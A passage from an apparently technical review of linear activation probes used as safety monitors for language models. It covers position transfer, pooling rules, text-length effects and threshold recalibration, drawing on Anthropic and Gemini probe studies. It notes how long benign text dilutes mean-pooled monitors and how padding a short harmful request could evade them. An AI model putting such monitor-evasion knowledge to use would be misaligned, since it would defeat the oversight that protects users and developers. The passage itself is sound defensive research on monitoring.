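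In the middle layers, the AUROC stayed at 1.0 throughout, although the original thresholds stopped working. The training token was a special marker and the later tokens were mostly moves, so the transfer didn't depend on the tokens being of the same kind. But this task is unusually likely to produce a shared direction, because the model needs the same information about the board before every move, while few properties of ordinary text matter in the same way at every token.

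Research on sentiment gives some evidence that a direction fitted at one position works at others in ordinary text. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted directions on the adjectives in short template reviews. They tested each direction on pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment, swapping only the part of the activations that lay along it. They had fitted no direction on verbs, but the test reviews contained verbs such as "enjoyed" or "hated" as well as new adjectives. In Pythia-1.4B, the swap reversed the model's preferred ending in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had found the direction, while a swap along a random direction never reversed it. The test covers adjectives and verbs together, so it doesn't show how well the direction works on verbs alone.

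Tigges and colleagues also found evidence that models gather information at particular token positions, a pattern they call the summarization motif. Their models collected sentiment at commas, full stops and neutral nouns such as "movie", then used the sentiment stored there. On real film reviews, removing the sentiment direction from the activations eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy. Removing it only at commas accounted for 36 of those 76 points.

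A model can therefore summarise at special positions and use the same direction there as at ordinary words, so evidence that the last token holds a summary doesn't show whether a probe trained on that token will work at others.

Other evidence suggests that probes learn different things at different positions. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to detect roles in sentences about a doctor and a nurse or a teacher and a student, then tested them on a driver and a passenger. At the token that names the person, the probes carried over to the new pair. At the end of the sentence, their accuracy was 0.28, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The paper attributes this reversal to the probing set-up, because it appeared in every part of the activations that the researchers tried.

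Li and Kim's grammaticality probes showed the opposite pattern, generalising more broadly at the end of the sentence. Taken together, the two studies show that the end of a sentence is not always the best place to find a direction that generalises. Neither study tested a probe at a position other than the one it was trained on, so both give only indirect evidence about transfer.

The results partly support both views. A direction found at one position also worked at another in the Sudoku model and, to a lesser extent, in Gemma-2-2B, but the LSTM encodes grammatical number in more than one way. Transfer seems most likely when the model uses the same information for the same purpose at both positions. It is less reliable between a word in the text and the position where the model is about to answer, because the activation there is also used to produce the answer.

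*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives another reason to treat the answer position separately. The study compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, on judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In the two model families with checkpoints from each training stage, Laubrock swapped activations between versions to find where this training had changed the models' answers. From the middle layers onward, the change transferred when the swapped activations came from positions after the text, but not when they came from the text itself.

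In a further experiment, adding 2,000 labelled examples to the training data changed the models' answers but barely affected probes on the text. After fine-tuning, a probe on the text may therefore still work while one at the answer position needs refitting, though Laubrock didn't test this for safety monitors.

A position mismatch can also arise by accident when a developer moves a monitoring method to a new model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the formatting before a model's reply is short in Gemma and longer in some other families. The third token from the end of the prompt is therefore a different kind of token in different families. A developer who counts back a fixed number of tokens could fit probes at two different positions while believing they are the same. Choosing the position by its role in the template, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, avoids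 this.

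## What changing the pooling rule or the text length does to recall and false alarms

A monitor usually applies one threshold to texts of very different lengths. As texts get longer, a probe that averages token scores misses more attacks, and a probe that takes the maximum score raises more false alarms.

### A worked example with ten harmful tokens

Suppose the token scores in a harmless text are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a harmful text, ten tokens have scores with a mean of 4 instead. The developer sets each threshold so that 1% of harmless 50-token texts trigger a false alarm.

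Under mean pooling, the score of a harmless 50-token text has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14, so the threshold is 2.33 × 0.14 = 0.33. Harmful texts of the same length score 10 × 4/50 = 0.8 on average, and the probe catches over 99.9% of them. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same ten tokens raise the mean by only 0.04, which is so far below 0.33 that recall is practically zero.

Resetting the threshold on harmless texts of 1,000 tokens lowers it to 0.074, but recall recovers only to 14% because moving the threshold doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise. Going from 50 to 1,000 tokens divides the signal by 20 but the noise by only √20, or about 4.5, so the signal falls from 5.7 times the noise to 1.3 times.

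Under max pooling, a harmless text avoids a false alarm only if all its tokens score below the threshold t. For 50 tokens, this has probability Φ(t)⁵⁰, where Φ(t) is the chance that one token scores below t. Setting this probability to 0.99, for a false alarm rate of 1%, gives t = 3.54. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens is 20 times as long, so its chance of a false alarm at the same threshold is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Recall stays almost perfect, because at least one of the ten harmful tokens nearly always scores above 3.54. Raising the threshold to 4.26 brings the false alarm rate back to 1% and leaves recall at about 99%.

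| Text length and threshold | Mean: recall | Mean: false positives | Max: recall | Max: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | >99.9% | 1% | >99.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 tokens, same threshold | 0% | 0% | >99.9% | 18% |
| 1,000 tokens, reset threshold | 14% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 tokens, same threshold | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 tokens, reset threshold | 1% | 1% | 43% | 1% |

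The threshold that max pooling needs grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n) for n tokens. It is still only 5.61 at a million tokens, but that is well above the harmful tokens' mean score of 4, and the probe misses more than half of the harmful texts. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for attention inside a language model. To keep retrieval accuracy fixed, the margin of the decisive evidence has to grow at least in proportion to √(log N), where N is the effective number of distractors.

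Averaging over short windows and taking the highest average works much better if the ten harmful tokens are adjacent. With ten-token windows, the noise falls to 0.32 and the harmful window still averages 4. A threshold of 2.2 is then about seven standard deviations above the harmless average and almost six below the harmful one, so the probe makes hardly any errors even in a text of a million tokens.

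False alarms still grow with text length when the probe uses windows. If the developer set the threshold to give exactly 1% false alarms at 50 tokens, about 20% of harmless texts would raise an alarm at 1,000 tokens, because the number of windows grows with the number of tokens. Windows do let the developer raise the threshold without losing recall. This no longer works if the harmful tokens are so scattered that no window contains more than one, since the best window then averages only about 0.4 above the noise.

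### How real texts differ from the example

Real token scores are correlated, which affects the two rules differently. If scores moved together in blocks of ten tokens, a 50-token text would have five independent chances of a false alarm and a 1,000-token text would have 100. That is still 20 times as many, so a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate at 50 tokens would still give 18% at 1,000. Correlation between neighbouring tokens changes the threshold the developer needs, but false alarms still grow with text length.

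Correlation across a whole text is worse for averaging. Some texts might score slightly higher throughout, for example because of their subject or language. If every pair of tokens in a text has a correlation of 0.01, the noise in the mean can't fall below 0.1, however long the text is. With a reset threshold, recall for mean pooling at 1,000 tokens then drops from 14% to less than 3%. A shared offset this small barely affects the maximum.

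The normal distribution also makes extreme scores very rare. They may be more common in real data, and a long text is more likely to contain a kind of token that was absent from the training data. False alarms under the maximum could therefore grow faster than in the example.

The example also keeps the amount of harmful text fixed. If a tenth of the tokens were harmful at every length, they would always raise the mean by 0.4, while the noise in the mean would fall as the text got longer, so longer texts would be easier to classify. This may be why mean pooling tied with the maximum on one of the two models in Fujikawa and Sato's experiments on long answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported, so longer answers needed more errors to meet that threshold.

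Length can also separate the classes by itself. Suppose the probe has learned nothing, so every token score is random, but positive texts have 1,000 tokens and negative texts have 50. For one positive and one negative text, the highest of the 1,050 scores is in the positive text with a probability of 1,000/1,050, so max pooling has an AUROC of 0.95. If the lengths are swapped, the AUROC is 0.05.

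Text length alone can separate positive from negative examples. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) reports on probes that detect when a model's output falls into a repetitive loop. Every looping response ran to the 4,096-token limit, and a rule that only checked for this limit had an almost perfect AUROC. A comparison of pooling rules therefore needs positive and negative texts of similar lengths, or at least with the length difference that the monitor will encounter in use.

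Averaging can also shift the scores of short texts enough to change the probe's verdicts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* switched from mean pooling to the last token, which removed the division by text length. On one dataset of short factual claims, the share classified as true fell from 66% to 55%, but AUROC did not improve.

Reading only the last token avoids explicit averaging, but the language model still has to move the evidence to that token through attention, which is itself a weighted average. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe. They placed harmful and harmless passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Recall on unsafe texts fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while recall on safe texts fell by about one.

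To test whether length alone caused the loss, Chen and colleagues also filled the same lengths with repeated copies of the harmful passage. Average recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was neutral text. Most of the loss therefore came from neutral text diluting the harmful passage. In the six guardrails they examined closely, the share of the last token's attention that went to the harmful passage shrank by a factor of three to five. These guardrails are complete language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about probes, but a last-token probe depends on the same attention mechanism.

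### Training on averages and deploying a moving average

One response to dilution is to keep mean pooling for training and change only the deployment rule. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested this approach at Anthropic in 2025. Their exponential-moving-average (EMA) probe is trained like any mean-pooled probe. In use, it scores every token and keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens:

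mₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁, with m₀ = 0.

The text's score is the highest value mₜ reaches, so a harmful passage can raise an alarm even if thousands of harmless tokens follow it.

At α = 0.5, the value they used, the rule is closer to a maximum over single tokens than the word "average" suggests, because the latest token gets half of the weight and the last four together get 94%. For the five token scores −2, 0, 4, 1 and −1, the running averages are −1, −0.5, 1.75, 1.38 and 0.19. The rule takes the highest of these, 1.75, whereas the plain mean of the scores is 0.4 and their maximum is 4. If the noise is independent across tokens, the running average has 58% of the standard deviation of a single token score, compared with 25% for the mean of a 16-token window.

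The Anthropic version turns each token score into a probability before averaging, which limits how much one token can raise the running average. A single token with a probability near 1 among tokens near 0 raises the average to only 0.5, and two in a row raise it to 0.75. The version that Kramár and colleagues later tested on Gemini averages the raw scores, according to its published formula, so a single token that scores 20 raises the average by 10. Two probes with the same name can therefore differ greatly in their sensitivity to outliers.

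Cunningham and colleagues trained their 2025 probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous questions, disguised using various methods, some of which were absent from training, and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier defence. They compared results using a variant of AUROC for low false positive rates, which He and colleagues later adopted.

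With plain mean pooling, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, a language model that needed about 0.6% of the main model's computation. When a moving average replaced the mean, the probe did better than a classifier that needed 2% of that computation but worse than one that needed 9%. A different probe, applied to the last token of an appended question about biological harm, did about as well as the moving-average probe but took more computation because the main model had to process the question.

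The training procedure was the same for the plain mean and the moving average, so the large difference between them came from the deployment rule. This is good evidence that an intentional mismatch can help. But none of the test prompts came from people attacking this probe, and an attacker who targeted it might do better.

The mismatch also required a much stronger penalty on large weights during training, because scores vary much more between single tokens than between averages. The researchers set the penalty 100 times as high for mean-trained probes as for last-token probes. As the penalty grows, the direction found by logistic regression approaches the difference between the two classes' average activations. That direction doesn't depend on long averages to cancel token-level noise, which may help explain why the probe still worked on a few tokens at a time. The researchers said they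 chose the strong penalty to make the moving average work, so it might have made the plain mean perform worse.

### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how pooling mismatches and length shifts interact. Their probes use activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts (under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns.

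The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the equivalent of several thousand pages. The researchers made them by combining a short request with the contents of several software repositories. The harmless prompts contained an ordinary coding question, while the attacks contained a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A monitor that averages over an attack prompt therefore has to detect a few harmful sentences among thousands of pages of other text.

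The results for each design come from the training run with the lowest validation loss out of 100. The researchers chose the threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The validation prompts were all short, so except for one probe trained on long texts, the study measures what happens when a developer fits both the probe and its threshold on short texts and then deploys them on very long ones.

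The table sorts the results by training rule and deployment rule. "Maximum" means adding up each head's highest token score. "Windows" means taking an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeping the highest average. Probes trained with attention, windows or maximum have ten heads unless the table gives another number.

| Training rule | Deployment rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | Short attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts |
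|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
| Mean | Moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.01% |
| Attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% |
| Attention | Maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 1.88% |
| Windows | Windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| Windows | Maximum | 1.73% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 0.5% |
| Windows, 20 heads | Windows | 5.19% | 1.0% | 11.37% | 0.5% |
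| Windows, 20 heads | Maximum | 0.0% | 6.53% | 8.35% | 0.4% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.3% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | Maximum | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 1.12% |
| Attention, with long texts | Attention | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% |

The mean and attention probes used the same pooling rule in training and deployment but still missed nearly all the long attacks. They also raised almost no false alarms, as expected from dilution. Changing only the deployment rule reduced missed attacks but increased false alarms. The moving average missed few long attacks but flagged more than one in eight long harmless prompts. The attention-trained probe, when deployed with the maximum rule, caught every attack but flagged 44% of harmless prompts.

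Replacing the mean with the moving average left the false alarm rate on short prompts at about 1% but raised it on long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%. A developer who tested only short prompts would have concluded that the new rule slightly reduced both misses and false alarms.

The same weakness appeared in harmless cybersecurity conversations that were not extremely long. The user in these conversations seems to be working towards an attack but never asks for one. The moving average gave false alarms on 75% of them, compared with 8% for the plain mean. For the attention-trained probe, switching to the maximum increased the false-alarm rate from 3% to 70%. These percentages come from only 61 conversations, but the differences are too large to be explained by chance.

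### Why windows survived the switch

A probe trained with attention pooling can give a token in a harmless text a high score, and the training loss will hardly penalise it if the probe also gives that token little weight. In the earlier three-token example, the weighted result was −1.35 although one token scored 3. Taking the maximum score ignores the weights, so these high scores can cause false alarms. A text of 900,000 tokens has many tokens that could score high enough to cause one.

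Training with windows leaves fewer of these hidden high scores. The loss depends on the highest-scoring window in each text, so training lowers any window that scores too high in a harmless text. Attention can still give a token little weight, but only by shifting weight to the few other tokens in its window. This would explain why switching to the maximum raised false alarms on long texts by only 0.6 percentage points for the window-trained probe, although the study didn't test this explanation separately.

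The two versions of the window-trained probe differ by only a few errors. Almost all the published rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 attacks. If so, the matched version missed seven attacks and the mismatched version missed four. On 812 long harmless prompts, the matched version raised 10 false alarms and the mismatched version raised 15. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the matched version had the lower overall error 48% of the time, so neither is clearly better. They selected the matched version for further experiments because its results varied less between runs.

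Using the same pooling rule in training and deployment does not guarantee a low false alarm rate. The 20-head probe that used the maximum in both flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, more than any mismatched probe. The ten-head version flagged 7.76%.

Adding up the maxima of many heads makes the effect of length worse. In the worked example, the expected maximum of a harmless text rises from 2.25 at 50 tokens to 3.24 at 1,000. If a probe adds up 20 independent heads, the expected total rises from 45 to 65, while a threshold set for 1% false alarms at 50 tokens is only about 50. Almost every harmless text of 1,000 tokens would then raise an alarm, compared with 18% for one head. This happens because the increases from all the heads add up while their random variations partly cancel out, which leaves the threshold relatively close to the short-text average. Real heads are not independent.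 The results of probes deployed with the maximum also varied a lot between random starting points, so the exact figure of 82% may partly depend on which run scored best on the validation data.

Using the maximum in both training and testing can work. AlphaEvolve, an automated system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, found a more elaborate probe design that takes both the highest and the lowest values across tokens and penalises large or overlapping weights. This probe missed 4.76% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of the long harmless prompts. Its training data contained only short texts, but AlphaEvolve had used error rates on some long texts to choose between designs, which gave this probe an advantage over the simpler ones.

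### What the errors cost and where the threshold goes

Whether the moving average improves on the mean depends on the weight given to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues report an overall weighted test error of 6.18% for the mean and 8.63% for the moving average. But these totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the 5 in their stated formula. The moving average does better when the error is recalculated from the published error rates with a weight of 5, at about 8.5% against 12.3% for the mean.

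For the attention-trained probe, switching to the maximum raises the weighted error at both weights, from 3.5% to 21.9% with a weight of 2 and from about 7.3% to 19.7% with a weight of 5. Most of the increase comes from false alarms on long prompts.

Part of that damage came from where the threshold was set. In a separate analysis, the researchers reduced the weight of missed attacks to 1, which led to higher thresholds. The attention-trained probe with max pooling then flagged 3.82% of long harmless prompts instead of 43.97%, and it missed 2.16% of long attacks. On short prompts, however, the share of attacks it missed rose from 8.35% to 24.13%. Raising a single threshold to suit long texts makes the monitor less sensitive to short attacks, because a short text has fewer tokens that could produce a very high score.

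Changing the weights can also change which of the 100 training runs has the lowest validation loss, so the comparison is not completely controlled. Not every mismatched probe recovered so well. The mean-trained probe under the moving average still flagged 4.19% of long harmless prompts and missed 4.76% of long attacks. Among the matched probes, the 20-head maximum still flagged 23% of long harmless prompts, and the attention probe, which had already missed most long attacks, missed more.

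The linear probes in this study may also be weaker than they need to be. When the researchers used the same training procedure on public datasets, their mean-pooled linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression in earlier work reached about 0.95. They attribute the difference to training settings chosen for much larger probes. A better-trained linear probe might have produced fewer stray high scores under the moving average, which is another reason not to treat 13.55% as typical of that rule.

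### Training on long texts

The attention probe also trained on long texts missed 1.34% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.17% of long harmless prompts. Attention pooling can therefore handle very long texts, but training on short ones alone wasn't enough.

Including long texts made training 22 times as expensive. One prompt can have up to a million activations, and the full set didn't fit in accelerator memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out of it. The probe trained this way had the lowest weighted error in the study, 2.38%, but the window-trained probe with maximum pooling reached 2.50% without any long training texts. If missed attacks have a weight of 5, the window-trained probe has a slightly lower error, about 3.6% against 3.9%.

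A 22-fold increase may be acceptable for a developer who trains only one probe, because probes take little compute to begin with. It is a bigger obstacle when comparing thousands of designs, such as the about 2,500 tried in the AlphaEvolve search.

### Results without a large length shift

Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets about topics such as ethics, news and truthfulness, using Gemma-2-9B. Training and test texts came from the same source, so there was no deliberate length shift. Deploying the window probe with the maximum lowered its median AUROC from 0.979 to 0.976 with ten heads and from 0.978 to 0.970 with 20. The largest loss was on a set of everyday moral judgements, where AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.87 with 20 heads.

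Under these conditions, matching the pooling rules worked slightly better than switching them, and ordinary attention pooling did best of the simple designs, with a median AUROC of 0.983. Attention pooling can thus fail on long texts and still do very well elsewhere. The small losses from switching rules suggest that the ranking of texts holds up, but they don't show how many false alarms the switch would cause at a fixed threshold.

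In He and colleagues' chemical-weapons tests, the matched window probe was five points behind the ordinary attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B but about one and a half points ahead on Qwen3-8B. Those conversations were far shorter than the Gemini prompts, so attention was apparently not diluted enough to give windows a consistent advantage.

### Matching the rules or mixing them on purpose

The argument for always using the same rule in training and deployment is that the training loss then measures the errors the monitor will make. If an alarm depends on the highest token score, training should penalise high token scores in harmless texts. Mismatched rules can hurt performance even when text length doesn't change. Sadeghi and Becker lost up to 0.10 in AUROC by applying last-token directions to every token. The jump to 44% false alarms for Gemini's attention-trained probe shows the risk even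 more clearly.

Using the same pooling rule in training and at test doesn't ensure that scores behave the same way on long texts as on short ones. A mean over 900,000 tokens has different signal and noise from a mean over 200, and a maximum over 900,000 tokens has thousands of times as many chances to pick up a high score. Gemini's mean and attention probes both used matching rules, but the mean probe missed 99% of long attacks and the attention probe missed 88%. Someone who can train only on short texts has to match the rule or find one whose errors grow slowly with length, and may not find a rule that does both.

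Developers also have practical reasons to train with one pooling rule and deploy with another. Averaging reduces each training text to a single vector, which makes fitting a linear probe fast and stable. Training on a running maximum did worse in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That system trains on windows and deploys with a moving average, a much milder mismatch than training on a whole-text mean and applying the probe to a few tokens.

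The mismatched probes that worked well were trained in ways that limited the scores of short stretches of text. The Gemini study did this with windows, and Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 work used a strong penalty on the probe's weights. Gemini's attention training had no comparable constraint on tokens with little attention weight, and it produced the worst result of any mismatched probe. A developer who wants to change the pooling rule could check the highest token or window scores in long harmless texts before choosing a threshold.

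The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on how the monitor is used. If every alarm blocks a user's request, a rate of 13.55% on harmless long prompts is unacceptable. If an alarm only sends the prompt to a stronger classifier, the stronger classifier doesn't have to process more than 86% of harmless long prompts, and the probe still misses fewer than 2% of long attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found their moving-average probe particularly useful as the first of two such stages. It reduced the compute needed for monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance, and it was the best first stage they tested when total compute had to stay below 5% of that needed to run the largest model.

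## Can resetting the threshold repair the damage?

When a deployed probe misses too many harmful texts or flags too many harmless ones, resetting the threshold is the easiest fix because the developer doesn't have to retrain anything. It works only if the probe still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. A mismatch between the token positions used in training and deployment can shift all the scores by the same amount, stretch or compress them, shift them by an amount that depends on text length or token position, or bring the two classes' scores closer together relative to their spread.

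### Four kinds of damage

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for harmless texts, a mean of 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate and 75% recall. The table shows what happens when the scores change.

| Change to the scores | AUROC | Recall, old threshold | False positives, old threshold | Recall with one new threshold at 1% false positives | What restores 75% |
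|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 75% | 1% | 75% | – |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.983 | 37% | 0.04% | 75% | A new threshold |
| All scores halve | 0.983 | 5% | under 0.01% | 75% | A new threshold |
| Scores of long texts rise by 2 (half of each class is long) | 0.932 | 87% | 19% | 49% | Separate thresholds by length |
| Mean of harmful texts falls to 2 | 0.921 | 37% | 1% | 37% | Refitting, if the information is still there |

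The offset of 1 and the smaller separation each cut recall to 37%. Resetting the threshold to 1.33 restores the original performance after the offset. With the smaller separation, the same threshold also catches 75% of harmful texts, but it flags 9% of harmless ones.

A developer can often tell these two cases apart using only harmless texts, because the offset lowers the false positive rate to 0.04% while the smaller separation leaves it at 1%. A monitor that flags unexpectedly few texts may therefore just have too high a threshold. It may also have lost its signal, as when a mean-pooled probe is applied to much longer texts and resetting the threshold recovers very little recall.

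The AUROC can also mislead by falling when separate thresholds for short and long texts would repair the damage. When only the long texts shift, it falls to 0.932, almost as low as after the loss of separation, but within each length group it is still 0.983. The overall figure falls because a quarter of all pairs compare a short harmful text with a long harmless one, and the probe ranks only 76% of those correctly. With one new threshold for all texts, the monitor catches 83% of long harmful texts but only 15% of short ones. Thresholds of 2.33 for short texts and 4.33 for long ones restore 75% recall for both. A developer should compute the AUROC within each range of lengths before refitting a probe because its AUROC has dropped.

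The thresholds for Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku probes failed at later tokens, but the probes' AUROC stayed at 1.0, so the scores had moved without any loss of ranking. Sadeghi and Becker found that AUROC itself fell when they scored every token with a last-token direction, and no threshold on the pooled score can reverse that loss.

### Correcting for length and position

Instead of keeping a table of thresholds, a developer can standardise each score by length:

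s′ = (s − m(n)) / d(n),

where m(n) and d(n) are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of harmless texts with about n tokens. A single threshold on s′ then works for all lengths, provided that the scores have the same shape of distribution at each length. That may not hold under max pooling, where it is safer to set each threshold directly from the highest-scoring harmless texts of that length. Neither method requires harmful examples.

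Setting a separate threshold for each range of text lengths would help with a problem in the Gemini study, where raising a single threshold to suit long prompts made the probes miss more short attacks. But this takes more data. With 1,000 harmless texts, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depends on the ten highest scores, so ten ranges would need 10,000 texts for the same precision. Separate thresholds also equalise only the false positive rate. If recall is lower for long texts, an attacker can pad a short request with harmless material until it is long enough to be missed more often.

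An offset that depends on token position has to be corrected before pooling. Suppose an end-of-turn marker scores 5 in every text, ordinary tokens score 0, and each harmful text also contains one token that scores 4. The maximum score is then 5 for every text, so no threshold can separate the classes. Excluding the marker, or subtracting its usual score, changes the maximum to 0 for harmless texts and 4 for harmful ones. Under mean pooling, the marker adds 5/n to the score of a text with n tokens, so the offset varies with text length.

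Scores also shift with the kind of text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold that 10% of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, exceeded. The rate stayed at 10% on other text from the Pile, but was 3.8% on answers with many numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions. These rates are for single tokens, without pooling. Thresholds set separately for each length can therefore still be wrong when the mix of subjects changes.

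### What Platt scaling adds

Platt scaling converts scores into better probabilities by fitting two numbers, a and c:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + c))).

The developer fits the slope a and the constant c by logistic regression on labelled texts from deployment, with the probe's score as the only input. If the classes in the example are equally common, the right values are a = 3 and c = −4.5. If all scores fall by 1, changing c corrects the offset, and the values become a = 3 and c = −1.5. If all scores halve instead, changing a corrects the scale, and the values become a = 6 and c = −4.5.

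When the separation shrinks to 2, the right values are a = 2 and c = −2. The probabilities are then accurate again but less extreme. An average harmful text gets 0.88, down from 0.99. As long as a is positive, Platt scaling leaves the order of the texts unchanged, so it can't improve the AUROC or the recall at a given false positive rate. For a monitor that only raises an alarm or stays silent, it has the same effect as a new threshold.

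Platt scaling is more useful when another part of the system uses the probability itself. For example, McKenzie and colleagues' two-stage monitor sent uncertain cases to a language model, then averaged the probe's score and the language model's to get the final score. This assumes the two scores are on comparable scales. If a mismatch pushes the probe's probabilities close to 0 or 1, the probe can dominate the average even when it is wrong.

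The fitted constant c also depends on how common harmful texts are. In the undamaged example, a text at the threshold of 2.33 has a 92% chance of being harmful if half of all texts are harmful, but only an 11% chance if 1% are. A developer who fits Platt scaling on a balanced test set therefore has to adjust c by adding the logarithm of the ratio of harmful to harmless texts in real traffic.

A change in the proportion of positive cases can also make a new threshold look more useful than it is. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a video-language model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe had been standardised on balanced data, but in seven of the twelve test settings only 13% to 29% of cases were positive. In those seven settings, accuracy with the original threshold was on average 23 percentage points lower than with the best possible threshold.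 Resetting the threshold with eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap.

But even the best threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready", and the AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.76. Nearly all of the gain came from adjusting to the fact that most cases were negative. The same could happen with a safety monitor. If 1% of texts are harmful, a threshold that flags nothing is 99% accurate, so accuracy is a poor way to judge whether a reset has worked.

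### Why a probe fitted on averages is overconfident on single tokens

Averaging m tokens divides independent noise by √m, so a probe fitted on averages learns a scale suited to their small spread. On single tokens, its scores vary up to √m times as much, and the sigmoid turns them into probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

For example, suppose the average token value along the probe's direction is 0 in negative texts and 1 in positive texts, with independent noise of standard deviation 5 at every token. Averaging 100 tokens reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.5. If x is the average, the correct score is 4(x − 0.5). Whole-text scores then have a mean of −2 for negative texts and 2 for positive texts, with a standard deviation of 2 in each class, which gives well-calibrated probabilities and an AUROC of 0.92.

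When applied to single tokens, the same formula gives scores with the same two means but a standard deviation of 20. About 41% of all tokens get a probability above 0.99, but only 55% of these come from positive texts. A monitor that raises an alarm when any token's probability exceeds 0.99 would flag almost every text.

Dividing the scores by 10 would restore their original spread, but the probe would still be overconfident. The correct slope is proportional to the difference between the class means divided by the variance of the noise, and the variance is 100 times as large for single tokens. Platt scaling would therefore give a = 0.01. Nearly all the probabilities would then lie between 0.4 and 0.6. They would be calibrated but not very useful, since the AUROC on single tokens is only 0.56. A probe fitted on single tokens and applied to averages is underconfident.

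The factor of √m is an upper limit for tokens whose noise is independent or positively correlated. At the correlation of 0.25 in the earlier example, the factor is only about two when averaging over 100 tokens. The ranking then degrades less, so recalibration leaves a more useful probe.

### When averaging divides the signal by text length

Averaging can also change the scale from one dataset to the next. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested probes that judge whether a claim is true. For each claim, it made two prompts that ended in "Is this claim true? Yes" and "Is this claim true? No", and gave the probe the difference between their activations. The prompts differ only in the last token, so averaging over L tokens just divides the last-token difference by L:

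(h_Yes − h_No) / L.

The paper confirmed this on 5,030 short factual claims, where the averaged and last-token differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99999.

Prompts typically had 17 to 20 tokens for the factual claims and about 195 for the film reviews, so averaging made the signal about ten times weaker for the reviews. Suppose a probe's direction gives a last-token difference of 60 for true claims and 20 for false ones. At 20 tokens, averaging turns these into 3 and 1, and a probe with a bias of −2 scores the claims 1 and −1. At 200 tokens, they become 0.3 and 0.1, and the same probe scores the claims −1.7 and −1.9. It still ranks the true claim higher but now classifies both as false.

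If every text had 200 tokens, a threshold of −1.8 would fix this, as would Platt scaling with a = 10 and c = 18. With mixed lengths, no single threshold or pair of Platt values works in general. Multiplying the averaged difference by L/20 before adding the bias works without labels, because it gives 3 and 1 at every length and so restores the original scores of 1 and −1. The paper's probe read only the last token, which avoided the problem.

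The change had a modest effect on ranking and a larger one on verdicts. The paper tested two kinds of probe on 15 models and five datasets. AUROC rose by 0.022 for probes fitted by the difference of averages and did not change for logistic regression. The paper also measured false agreement, the share of false claims that the probes of two different models both classify as true. It fell from 11.0% to 9.1% for the difference of averages and from 12.2% to 8.8% for logistic regression. The logistic probes made fewer shared mistakes but ranked claims no better, as one would expect if the main problem was scale.

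These figures come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so they reflect differences in length within each dataset. Moving a probe from short claims to film reviews would involve a much larger change of scale. According to the paper, the effects follow claim length, but the evidence is mixed. The largest fall, of nine percentage points, was on a dataset with a median claim length of 58 tokens, while two other datasets had medians of 121 and 187. The dataset with the largest fall also had only 277 claims, so the fall may be partly due to chance.

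The paper reset each probe's threshold on an unseen dataset, without using labels, so that the probe accepted the same share of claims as in training. This is reasonable if true claims are about equally common in both datasets. But safety probes are often trained on data that is half harmful, and the same method would then make them flag half of real traffic.

### What calibration studies have measured

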